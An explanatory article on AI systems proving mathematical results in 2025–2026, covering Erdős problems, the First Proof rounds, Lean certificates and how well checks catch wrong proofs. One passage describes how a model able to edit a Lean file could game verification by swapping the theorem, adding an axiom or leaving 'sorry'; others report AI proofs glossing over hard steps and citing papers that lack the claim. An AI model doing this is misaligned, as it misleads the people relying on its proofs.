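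Alpöge wrote the nearly 100-page paper with Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed and said he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result clearly.

Other people then did that work. By the second week of September, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago had written a note that streamlined the argument, and had done enough of the calculations to convince himself it was right. Boris Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, had produced a formal proof of a version of the statement. An influential 1996 paper had claimed that no such structure could exist, but mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Abouzaid said the formal proof was making people confident that the statement is correct, but that the effort to understand Alpöge's proof, and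 how it relates to the formal one, had only just begun. Engel expects the construction to have interesting consequences as people generalize it, which will be hard to do until they understand it.

Pagano's work on the Cohen–Lenstra proof shows what an explanation can add. The agents had found a way to shorten the condition on a class x. With the group operation written as addition, the condition is 5x = 0, which involves five copies of x. The agents introduced a second element, y = 2x, which turns the condition into 2y = −x, because 5x = 0 is the same as 4x = −x. The equations y = 2x and 2y = −x each involve only three elements, counting repeats, which brings the problem closer to the case Davenport and Heilbronn had solved. Much of the difficulty remained, and the agents needed ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time, to show that the errors cancel.

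After studying the proof, Pagano turned the trick into a general method for any odd prime, using extra elements and a lattice of relations among them. He then gave the method back to the agents, and 新智元 lists three results:

- a new proof of Davenport and Heilbronn's theorem
- a bound on the average squared size of the corresponding group for the prime 3, which implies that a fixed share of quadratic fields, real and imaginary, have a number of classes divisible by 3
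- a better upper bound for the prime 7, where the total is now at most about X^1.2758

A person's explanation thus led directly to new theorems, although the agents proved them. Aletheia 2, another DeepMind system, contributed to that explanation by helping to digest Cogentic's long output and draw out the general framework. It also found the bound for the prime 7.

Ryu's result spread faster than either of these. He and Jang announced the proof for the smooth version online on 21 October 2025. Three days later, Radu Boţ, Jalal Fadili and Dang-Khoa Nguyen sent them a manuscript that built on the post and covered infinite-dimensional spaces and a related algorithm called FISTA. Ryu's proof was much shorter and easier than the six-sphere argument, so the comparison is not a fair test of writing. But anyone in the field could read his proof in a few minutes and see where else it might apply,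 just as Tao's account of the Jacobian map helped other mathematicians see why that example works.

### Differences between fields

In his early-2026 interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that how much a mathematician gains from a model depends on the field. He thought models were strong in optimization and better than he was at proving inequalities, but "just not that good" in algebraic geometry and number theory. He said a model would make a real attempt at a question in combinatorics, but in algebraic geometry it would mostly look for something close in the literature and add one or two steps of reasoning.

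Litt gave two reasons for the difference. He suspected that specialists at the AI companies had produced more training data in some areas than in others. The second reason was that code helps more with some questions than with others. A model can write a program to search for a counterexample to an inequality, but Litt doubted that any program would help with a conjecture about, say, the intermediate Jacobian of a cubic threefold, an object in algebraic geometry.

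This no longer describes what the best models can do. The unit distance proof used advanced number theory, and the Cohen–Lenstra theorem and the Riemann hypothesis also belong to number theory. The Jacobian conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry, and the six-sphere problem to complex geometry. Models may still perform much better in some fields than in others, but number theory and geometry are no longer good examples of what they cannot do.

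Litt's point about everyday gains is harder to dismiss. Several of these results came from models that most mathematicians cannot use, and none shows how much time a public model saves on an ordinary geometry problem. Tools such as AlphaEvolve still need a question whose answers a program can score, and the participants in the AlphaEvolve study worked in combinatorics, geometry and probability.

Models may seem better at some fields than others because of the tools rather than the mathematics. Zhang and colleagues tested public models on two theorems about the numerical solution of differential equations. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a verified proof on every attempt when given a well-formed statement in Lean, but failed when the statement was incompatible with the installed version of the software. Two theorems are a small sample, but a mathematician whose field has few definitions in Lean could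 easily run into this problem and conclude that the model is bad at the subject.

Litt also warned that people may misreport how much models help them, because the tools are new and fun to use, and few users run careful tests. At the time, he doubted that better literature search had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. His warning applies to Ryu's estimate of 12 hours instead of weeks, and to Aaronson's guess that he and Witteveen would have needed a week or two to find their function without GPT-5. Neither man could test his estimate by repeating the work without the model. Ryu's stronger evidence is that he and others had tried the problem before and made no progress.

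## Telling a correct proof from a convincing wrong one

Jang and Ryu threw out about 80% of the arguments that ChatGPT gave them because they could tell those arguments were wrong. This is hard to do, since a model writes wrong arguments in the same notation and confident tone as correct ones. A model that is right one time in five is of little use to someone who can't tell which arguments are correct.

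### What a passed check is worth

Let p be the share of a model's attempts that are correct, s the chance that a correct proof passes some check, and f the chance that a wrong proof passes it. Then a share ps of all attempts are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. Among the proofs that pass, the share that are right is therefore

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If 2% of 10,000 attempted proofs of open problems are correct, 200 are correct and 9,800 are wrong. A check that accepts 95% of correct proofs passes 190 of them. If it also accepts 10% of wrong proofs, it passes 980 of those, so only 190 of the 1,170 accepted proofs are correct, or about 16%. If it accepts only 0.1% of wrong proofs, about ten of them pass, and about 95% of the accepted proofs are correct.

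| Share of attempts that are correct (with s = 95%) | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 66% | 95% |
| 10% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| 70% | 96% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A check that passes one wrong proof in ten is good enough for a model that is usually right, but nearly useless for one that is usually wrong. Rejecting correct proofs does less damage. If 2% of a model's proofs are correct (p) and the check passes 0.1% of the wrong ones (f), then even if the check rejected half of the correct proofs, 91% of the proofs that passed would be correct.

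Checking a proof twice can help. If each check passes 10% of wrong proofs and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. In practice the mistakes probably are related, because a second reader is likely to miss the same subtle gaps as the first.

### Two hundred answers read by mathematicians

The largest published test of reading as a check comes from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 this DeepMind-led team ran Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language and has its own AI verifier to look for errors. The verifier let 212 answers through, few enough for people to examine. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, quickly cut these down to 27, and specialists then went through those carefully.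 The team could not classify 12 of the answers. The other 200 came out like this:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean to ask | 50 |
| Correct, because Aletheia found a published solution | 5 |
| Correct, but people later found an earlier solution | 4 |
| Correct and apparently new, in whole or in part | 4 |

Only four of the answers that a team member had to read (2%) were new results, and the team's experts thought none of them would make a research paper by itself. The verifier saved a lot of reading but was a weak check. At most 637 of the 700 attempts were wrong, and the verifier passed 137 of those, so f was at least 21%.

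The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating the 13 useful answers out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. Some of the 13 were solutions already in the literature, and the problems were called "open" only because the website labeled them that way.

Experts also disagree about whether a proof is correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051. The answer relied at one point on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four thought this was standard enough to accept, but the fifth marked the proof wrong. A debate did not settle the matter, so the team published the output of a different run.

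### A second model as the judge

Using one model to grade another is cheap, and the reported accuracy can look high. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), an AI judge checked each proof eight times and accepted it only if it found no error in any check. People then graded 600 of the proofs, from six fields of mathematics, and agreed with 91.3% of the acceptances.

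But about half of the proofs in that collection were correct. The published shares imply that the judge accepted roughly 80% of correct proofs and 7% of wrong ones. If it did equally well on attempts at open problems, of which only 2% were correct, 19% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. It would probably do worse, because research proofs are longer and use less familiar material.

Other tests are too small to give a firm figure for f. *SnapJudge* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to score proofs from submissions to a machine learning conference. The model reported a serious problem in 12 of 17 proofs that reviewers had found flawed and in 2 of 13 that they had called correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) offers a test set of 16 research-level proofs, only three of them correct. Its graders check whether each proof addresses the assigned problem before they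 look for errors, which is sensible because 50 of Aletheia's answers were correct but addressed the wrong question.

An AI judge may also miss errors, even when experts confirm most of the ones it flags. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. An AI judge flagged 29 errors in three runs of Claude Opus 4.6, and two experts confirmed 26 of them, so the judge raised few false alarms. How many errors it missed is less certain, because the experts read only a sample of the other proofs. The judge found no errors in the proofs by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but these theorems are among the best known in mathematics.

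### Testing by calculation

You can check some claims with arithmetic alone. Anyone could check Alpöge's map by substituting his three points and expanding the determinant. But you can't check most results this way. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release (21%) are counterexamples like his.

Calculation cannot prove a general claim, and small cases can mislead, as Erdős problem 125 shows. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and let B be the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The problem concerns how many numbers are the sum of one from A and one from B. DeepMind's formal search proved in May 2026 that these sums have lower density zero, meaning that for suitable values of N, they make up as small a share of the numbers up to N as you like. But the first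 number that is not such a sum is 62, so somebody who stopped checking at 50 might reasonably guess that the sums include nearly everything.

If a theorem is true, numerical tests of its conclusion cannot expose a wrong proof. Catching the error requires testing the intermediate steps. A false lemma often fails in some small case, so this is one of the more useful checks for someone who can program but cannot follow the whole argument.

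### What a Lean certificate guarantees

Mathematicians build on earlier theorems, so errors accumulate. If a result depends on 1,000 others, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) concludes that even an AI with 99.99% accuracy would be unusable for mathematics. This is too strong, because published human papers also contain errors and mathematicians cope with them. But the accumulation of errors explains the interest in a check that almost never accepts a wrong proof.

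Lean comes close to settling whether a proof is correct because its kernel, a small program, checks each elementary step, no matter who wrote the proof or how persuasive it is. The weak points are outside the kernel. A model that can edit the file could replace the theorem with an easier one, add the conclusion as an axiom, or leave in the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

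In its test on 68 Erdős problems, Epoch AI closes these loopholes with a program called Comparator. The program accepts a submission only if the proof is of exactly the original statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check when replayed in a sealed environment. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment.

Anyone relying on a Lean proof also has to trust that the Lean statement matches the original problem, and most of the practical trouble arises here. Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n of at least 2, the fraction 4/n is a sum 1/x + 1/y + 1/z, with x, y and z positive whole numbers. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. In Lean, division of natural numbers rounds down, so 4/5 and 1/2 both equal 0. If someone carelessly used this division when translating the conjecture, x = y = z = 2 would work for every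 n from 5 upwards. Lean would correctly certify the proof, but it would not be a proof of the conjecture.

Professionals make such mistakes too. AI wrote 18 of the 68 formal statements in Epoch AI's test. These passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

### A search where nobody reads the failures

The DeepMind team that solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems in May 2026 used Lean to check proofs from the start. Each of the 344 unsolved problems could take up to 3,000 episodes, so there may have been about a million failed episodes. If Lean had wrongly accepted even 0.1% of them, the nine real proofs would have been mixed in with about 1,000 false ones. Instead, the experts only had to check that nine formal statements matched the original questions, whereas Aletheia's readers had faced 137 flawed proofs.

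The same agent attempted 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences and their known or suspected properties. Gemini translated the conjectures into Lean. To guard against bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms of its sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly translated and previously unproved. That is 9%, compared with 2.5% for the Erdős problems.

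Tsoukalas and colleagues tested whether the agent needed its complex design. In the full version, copies of Gemini share a database of partial proofs, and a cheaper model ranks these so that later attempts can start from the ones that look most promising. The copies can also send small steps to AlphaProof, a specialized system for proving statements in Lean. The basic version has neither feature and also solved all nine problems.

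On two of the harder problems, 125 and 138, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic one, but on the other four in the main comparison it cost about twice as much. AlphaProof alone solved none. The comparison is a little unfair to the basic agent because the team chose the nine problems that the full agent had solved. Nobody ran the basic agent on the other 344, so it might have solved some that the full agent could not.

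The quoted cost of a few hundred dollars per problem leaves out much of the expense, because the team had to run the agent on all 353 problems to find the nine it could solve.

### The wrong theorem, or an old one

The agent's formal proofs exposed mistakes in the questions. Problem 125 and part of problem 741 were originally stated in terms of "density". This usually means natural density, the limit of a set's share of the numbers up to N, but for some sets that limit doesn't exist. The agent found proofs using natural density. The wording was then changed to "lower density" for one problem and "upper density" for the other, and the agent solved the corrected versions too. On a problem from Ben Green's list of open questions, it proved a version about real-valued functions before Green said he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version,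 and the agent proved in Lean that it worked.

Sometimes even the original source states a problem incorrectly. Aletheia gave a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as the website stated it. The website had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem there.

A correct proof of the right statement may not be new. Both Aletheia and a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found the same simple counterexample to Erdős problem 397. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces the problem to a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, though its authors apparently did not know that Erdős had asked the question. People also briefly credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving problem 333,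 which already had a published solution.

Feng and colleagues found these questions harder than checking the mathematics. At one stage they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they and others searched the literature. None was dropped because of a mathematical error. Lean could not have helped, because it has no information about what Erdős meant or what a journal printed in 1981. A model may also reproduce an argument from its training data without crediting anyone, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

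### First Proof

Old solutions are less of a problem if the questions have never been public. First Proof, a project run by Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, uses questions that came up in mathematicians' own research and that they have solved but not published. For the first round, described in *First Proof* (2026), the organizers posted ten questions in February with the answers encrypted. Anyone could try them for a week, and there was no formal grading.

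OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and at first thought that six of its proofs were probably correct. After comments from the organizers and other mathematicians, the company accepted that the proof for problem 2 was wrong but still considered the other five likely to be right, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Staff had missed the error even though they had used ChatGPT to help verify the proofs, asked the model to expand some steps after expert feedback, and picked the best of several attempts on some problems.

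In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, without human help, and 30 specialists graded the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written them. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a borderline proof passed as needing only minor revisions if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the error without anyone having to review the fix. Otherwise, it failed. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing proof.

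The referees often complained that the proofs covered routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest one, saying that it followed from "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claim. This pattern is especially likely to mislead non-specialists, because most of the proof is correct and the crucial step looks routine. The graders of problem 1051 disagreed over a similar step. Li and colleagues found a related tendency in AI proofs of Euclid's propositions. About 40% of the citations in the AI proofs were to basic definitions and assumptions, compared with 13% in the standard human text, and Fable's proofs were more than twice as long on average.

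By the third round, in October 2026, the best systems were right most of the time:

| System | Correct, June | Correct, October | Cost of the ten problems, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines several models | 7 | 9 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's best public model, asked directly | 5 | 7 | $36 |
| Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | not tested | 0 | about $2,000 |

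OpenAI's model, GPT-6 Astra, answered seven out of ten questions correctly. With p that high, even a mediocre check would leave few wrong proofs. But these questions had known proofs of at most 12 pages. On the 4,000 open problems that OpenAI posed to a model before its October release, the success rate was about 9%. At that rate, about half of the proofs that passed a check with f = 10% would be wrong.

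The third round also took points off for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave a question blank when they did not have a proof. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, answering raises a system's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems unanswered. A model that reliably left a question blank when it had no proof would be more useful to an inexperienced user than one that solved an extra problem or two, because the user could trust its answers more.

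The referees checked citations as well as correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. In the second round, three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting the contributor's published proof of a similar theorem. Several solutions reused that paper's terminology, and even its labels, without citing it.

After the second round, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* described the models as useful but deeply flawed assistants. That description was out of date on correctness within four months.

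### Automatic formalization by November 2026

It is now realistic for AI to turn many ordinary proofs into Lean, so that finding errors doesn't depend on a second model or an overworked referee. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems reported by September 2026 to have proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university competition. In June, *LeanMarathon* (2026) described a system that formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines.

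Anthropic then formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had begun the same task in 2024 with a multi-year grant, and had planned to assume the mathematics known by about the 1980s without formalizing it. Researchers have since moved on to formalizing whole papers, which is harder than formalizing one theorem because the definitions and results must fit together in a single project. *Paper2Lean* (2026) presents a system for this and tests it on 20 optimization papers.

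Many AI-generated proofs still lack complete formal verification. All ten results OpenAI announced in August had Lean certificates, but only 42% of those in the much larger October release had complete ones, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of the October proofs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) observes that most mathematics written by models comes with no built-in way to check it.

When a proof has a certificate, an expert has much less to check. For the Fermat proof, they need to read only the formal statement, not the millions of lines that prove it. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and any mathematician can confirm that the formal version is right. The six-sphere theorem is harder to check this way because the expert must also read the formal definition of a complex structure and everything it depends on. An error in any of those definitions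 could change the theorem, and the proof would still be valid.

An expert reader is therefore still necessary, but mainly to check the statement, the definitions and the comparison with earlier work. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reaches a similar view of the August results. It found no confirmed serious error remaining in any of the ten, but stressed that Lean had verified the encoded statements and that people had not independently reconstructed every ordinary-language proof. By November 2026, researchers had begun to build tests for the remaining work. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), for instance, concerns judging whether a Lean project matches the mathematics it is meant to express.

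### Readers with little training

Users without research training may have no colleague to ask, so it matters how well they can check a proof themselves. Two recent studies are relevant, but neither measured how often non-experts miss errors in proofs written by a model.

*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven people with at least a basic knowledge of Lean each tried to translate six theorems and their ordinary proofs into Lean, three with any AI tools they liked and three without. The tools raised the chance of a correct translation by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). Most participants did much of the work themselves and rejected suggestions that looked wrong. One, who reported limited experience of both Lean and mathematics, left nearly everything to the AI and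 got only one of the six right. This is one person using tools that are now outdated, and today's agents would probably have done better on the same theorems. But part of the participant's difficulty was judging whether a translation was correct, because a translation can compile in Lean and still state the wrong theorem.

In *LeanSide* (2026), students wrote proofs in ordinary language, and a system translated each step into Lean, checked it and translated the result back. Sometimes the system corrected a student's mistake during translation without mentioning it, then approved the corrected step. A student who had left out a matrix transpose, for example, could have the step approved because the system had added the transpose. In 11 cases students found their mistake by noticing that the approved version differed from what they had written, which the verdict alone would not have shown them.

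Even accurate feedback did not always persuade people. One student wrote an expression for the norm, or size, of a matrix, and the system flagged the operation as undefined. The student searched online, saw an AI-generated answer that began "Yes, you can", and read no further. The student went back to that answer only after a later message pointed out that a matrix cannot equal a single number. The answer referred to particular kinds of norm, which the proof had not specified, so the original feedback was correct.

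## What amateurs have proved, and what they needed from others

Amateurs have obtained new proofs from public models, but they have usually needed others to tell them what they had found. Amateurs also vary widely in how much mathematics they know, as three people who became active on Thomas Bloom's website in late 2025 show.

Liam Price, who was 23 in April 2026, has no advanced mathematical training, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) adds that he lives in southwest England and had not yet attended university. Quanta Magazine says he studied some mathematics in college but left before finishing. Both accounts may be right, because in England "college" often means a school for 16- to 18-year-olds.

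Kevin Barreto was a second-year mathematics student at the University of Cambridge that spring, so he was an amateur only in that he had no research training yet. He and Price became friends in the summer of 2025 on a Discord server about AI.

Wouter van Doorn, the customer service worker who nearly finished a master's degree, has the most training of the three. In 2024 he took six months' leave to finish his own mathematical projects, partly because he expected language models to overtake him. He worked out his argument on problem 1102 without relying on AI.

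### Problem 333

In December 2025 Price and Barreto began giving ChatGPT batches of open Erdős problems. Scientific American reports that they started with a free version and picked problems at random, until an AI researcher gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription. They soon noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved. So they worded their prompts to make each problem sound easier than it was, which Barreto calls "gaslighting".

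Early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which is about sums of sets of integers. He wrote that, as far as he and Price knew, this was the first open Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

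Checking the logic could not have caught this. Barreto and Price needed someone who knew the 1977 paper or could find it, and they found that person on the forum within hours, on Christmas Day.

### Problem 728

They next tried a question about factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, how large can the gap a + b − n be? For example, a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10 give a gap of 2, and 7! × 5! goes into 10! × 2! exactly 12 times.

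Without further conditions the question is trivial. If a = n, the gap equals b and the two products are identical, so the gap can be as large as you like. Erdős must have wanted to exclude such cases, but the wording on the website did not make clear how. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, records what happened next:

- On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a Lean proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument in ordinary language, and Harmonic's system Aristotle had turned it into Lean. Other users discussed what Erdős had meant and decided that this was only a partial result.
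- On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to the version that the forum had now settled on. The model said it could.
- On 6 January Aristotle finished a Lean proof of that version, and Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify it.

A user called KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for an earlier solution to this problem and found none. The proof still existed only as Lean code. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the forum's most prolific participant, used ChatGPT to rewrite it as an ordinary written proof and checked the text by hand.

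By the theorem, the gap can be as large as any constant times log n. More precisely, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, there are infinitely many examples in which the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, and both a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n.

The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. Write C(r, s) for the number of ways to choose s things from r. The condition then becomes that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), which one can check for one prime p at a time:

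- By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the exponent of p in C(2m, m) is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For m = 5 in binary, 101 + 101 has two carries, and C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 2² but not by 2³.
- It is enough for the number of carries to be at least as large as the exponent of p in each of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k.
- If p is larger than 2k, this always holds.
- If p is smaller, a typical m has many digits of at least p/2, and each of these forces a carry. The exponents are usually much smaller, because k is only about log m. Counting the exceptions shows that they cannot use up every m between M and 2M once M is large, so some m works for all the primes at once.

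Tao wrote that month that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously". He attributed the lack of earlier solutions to the fact that hardly anyone had had the chance to try it. Erdős had misformulated the question, and people had reconstructed the intended version only in the previous few months.

The method was not new either. Forum members wrote to Carl Pomerance, who had studied similar questions, and he replied on 11 January that a modification of his own earlier argument should give much the same result. He then wrote it up, slightly improving some of the constants. By 11 January, AI had also solved problems 729 and 401, which needed only variations on the proof of 728.

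So the solution to problem 728 was a real first, but a small one. No person contributed a step of the proof, but people did supply the question, the literature search and a version that others could read.

### Problem 1196: the question and the prompt

The result that made Price well known concerns primitive sets. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so does {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each primitive set A (other than {1}) a score:

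f(A) = sum of 1/(a log a) over all a in A

Here log is the natural logarithm, so the set {2, 3}, for example, scores about 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02. Erdős showed in 1935 that the scores have an upper limit, and he later conjectured that no primitive set scores higher than the set of all primes, which scores about 1.6366. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved that conjecture in 2022 as part of his doctoral thesis.

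Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets whose members are all large. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, the score is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to 0 as x grows. The limit cannot be lower than 1, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats, form a primitive set whose smallest member is 2ᵏ, and the scores of these sets approach 1 as k increases. But the best upper bound anyone had proved, also by Lichtman, was about 1.399.

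Price knew none of this when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on Monday 13 April 2026, because he was just idly trying Erdős problems. A commenter copied his prompt from the shared chat into pr337h4m's Hacker News thread, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. In the prompt, Price told the model not to search the internet, presented the question as a test of how well it could craft original proofs, and asked for a complete proof or disproof. After stating the problem, he reminded the model that the argument may need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements". Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that Price entered only the problem statement, though the prompt contains no mathematical hints.

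The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds. Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Barreto, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman, who had spent seven years on the problem, learned of the solution from an unexpected email, according to BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma*.

### How the proof works

Specialists had all begun with the same sequence of moves. Tao told Scientific American that they had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". In hindsight, much of the earlier work amounts to repeatedly dividing a number by its largest prime factor, so that 12 always leads to 4, then 2, then 1. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, the paper that grew out of Price's chat, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) instead choose the divisor at random.

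The probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function Λ, which is standard in number theory. If q is a power of a prime p, then Λ(q) = log p, and otherwise Λ(q) = 0. The values of Λ at the divisors of n add up to log n. For n = 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2, log 3 and log 2, which add up to log 12.

Dividing each Λ(q) by log n therefore gives probabilities that add up to 1. Starting from 12, the rule is:

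| Divide by | Arrive at | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2/log 12, or 28% |
| 3 | 4 | log 3/log 12, or 44% |
| 4 | 3 | log 2/log 12, or 28% |

Repeating the step gives a random chain that ends at 1. Every number in the chain divides all the numbers before it, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set.

We can turn this into a bound by picturing a current that flows from larger numbers to smaller ones. An amount 1/(n log n) leaves each number n and splits according to the probabilities above. Almost the same amount reaches n from its multiples, and the differences for all n ≥ x add up to at most a constant divided by log x. The total flow from numbers of at least x to numbers below x is 1, up to an error of the same size.

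Now take a primitive set whose members are all at least x. The amount passing through each member is that member's contribution to the score, and no part of the current passes through two members. The score therefore cannot exceed the total that crosses x, apart from the small errors:

f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x)

The notation means the error is at most a constant divided by log x. This is stronger than the conjecture, which did not specify how fast the error shrinks.

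Alexeev and colleagues also explain why the old approach stalled. A version of the conjecture adapted to the largest-prime-factor rule is false, by a factor of about 1.78, so specialists who kept to that rule could not have got down to 1 without adding something else.

### From a poor text to a paper

Price could not have published the chat as it stood. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. But the argument itself was short, and Lichtman described it on the social media site X as a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs.

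Lichtman and Tao shortened the proof. According to Castelvecchi, GPT had not used the language of probability, but Tao saw that its solution implicitly connected the problem to probability. The paper makes that connection explicit, using the random chains described above.

Much of this work took place in public on Bloom's website. In the current described above, the amounts entering and leaving a number do not quite match. Tao conjectured that some other choice of amounts would balance exactly. George Lowther proved that such a choice exists, and Barreto and Will Sawin independently found a formula for it. Sawin is the number theorist who had improved the unit distance exponent, so matching his result was a serious contribution from Barreto, an undergraduate.

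The paper has eight authors, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao, and it proves much more than Price had asked for:

- Another autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro settled problem 1217, also from 1966, about long chains in which each number divides the next.
- The method gives a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem. Here people proposed the random chain and two of the lemmas, and GPT-5.4 Pro assisted.
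- It also proves a corrected form of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin that specialists regard as a master theorem for the subject. An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro helped with that proof.

The human authors wrote and reviewed the final version of every proof. Others have since used similar methods. Przemek Chojecki, for example, answered problem 858 with GPT-5.4.

Daniel Litt, who had been relatively unimpressed by AI's achievements in mathematics, called the solution of 1196 "reasonably interesting". Tao thought it was too early to judge its long-term significance. Without Barreto and the specialists, Price would have had a badly written text that he could not assess, about a problem whose importance he did not know.

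### Asking a fresh chat to check

Price filters what the models give him. He asks a chatbot for a solution, pastes the answer into a new chat, and asks the chatbot there to find mistakes. He repeats this until he has something that looks workable.

Checking a proof with a model is sensible, and many mathematicians now do it with their own drafts. But Castelvecchi reports that models still miss many errors and flag others that do not exist. A check that often passes wrong proofs is of little use when most attempts are wrong, and checking new drafts until one passes can make this worse. Suppose the checker passes 10% of wrong proofs. If the model never finds a correct proof, the chance that at least one of the first ten drafts passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and it approaches 100% as the user tries more drafts.

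The calculation is too pessimistic about errors, since a model may fix one after a valid objection, but it is also too optimistic because it treats the ten verdicts as independent. The copy that checks the proof has the same training as the copy that wrote it, so if it misses a gap once, it will probably miss it again in the next draft. Someone who understands the subject can prevent this by explaining what is wrong, as Scott Aaronson did when GPT-5 first answered him incorrectly, but Price says he can't do that.

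He relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who are able and willing to check the results. That works because Barreto can discard some bad proofs himself, and because after 728 and 1196 experts have reason to read what he sends them, though they might not reply to a stranger with an equally good proof.

### When Lean can stand in for an expert

A Lean certificate would seem to solve Price's problem. Barreto obtained one for 1196 with software from the company Math Inc. In May 2026, Castelvecchi described this as a rare case in which a computer could formalize such a result automatically.

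Commenters in the Hacker News thread argued about how much this helps. One had run Price's prompt, got an answer after 20 minutes, and wished they knew enough mathematics to tell whether it was right. Someone suggested asking the model to formalize the answer in Lean. Others objected that a person who can't judge the proof probably can't judge whether the Lean statement matches the problem. Someone replied that reading a statement is much easier than checking a long proof.

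Which side is right depends on the problem. The statement of 1196 involves only divisibility, logarithms, a sum and a limit, so a good undergraduate who had learned some Lean could check it. The difficulty with 728 was deciding which statement Erdős intended, and a user working alone with Lean would have stopped at the partial result of 4 January.

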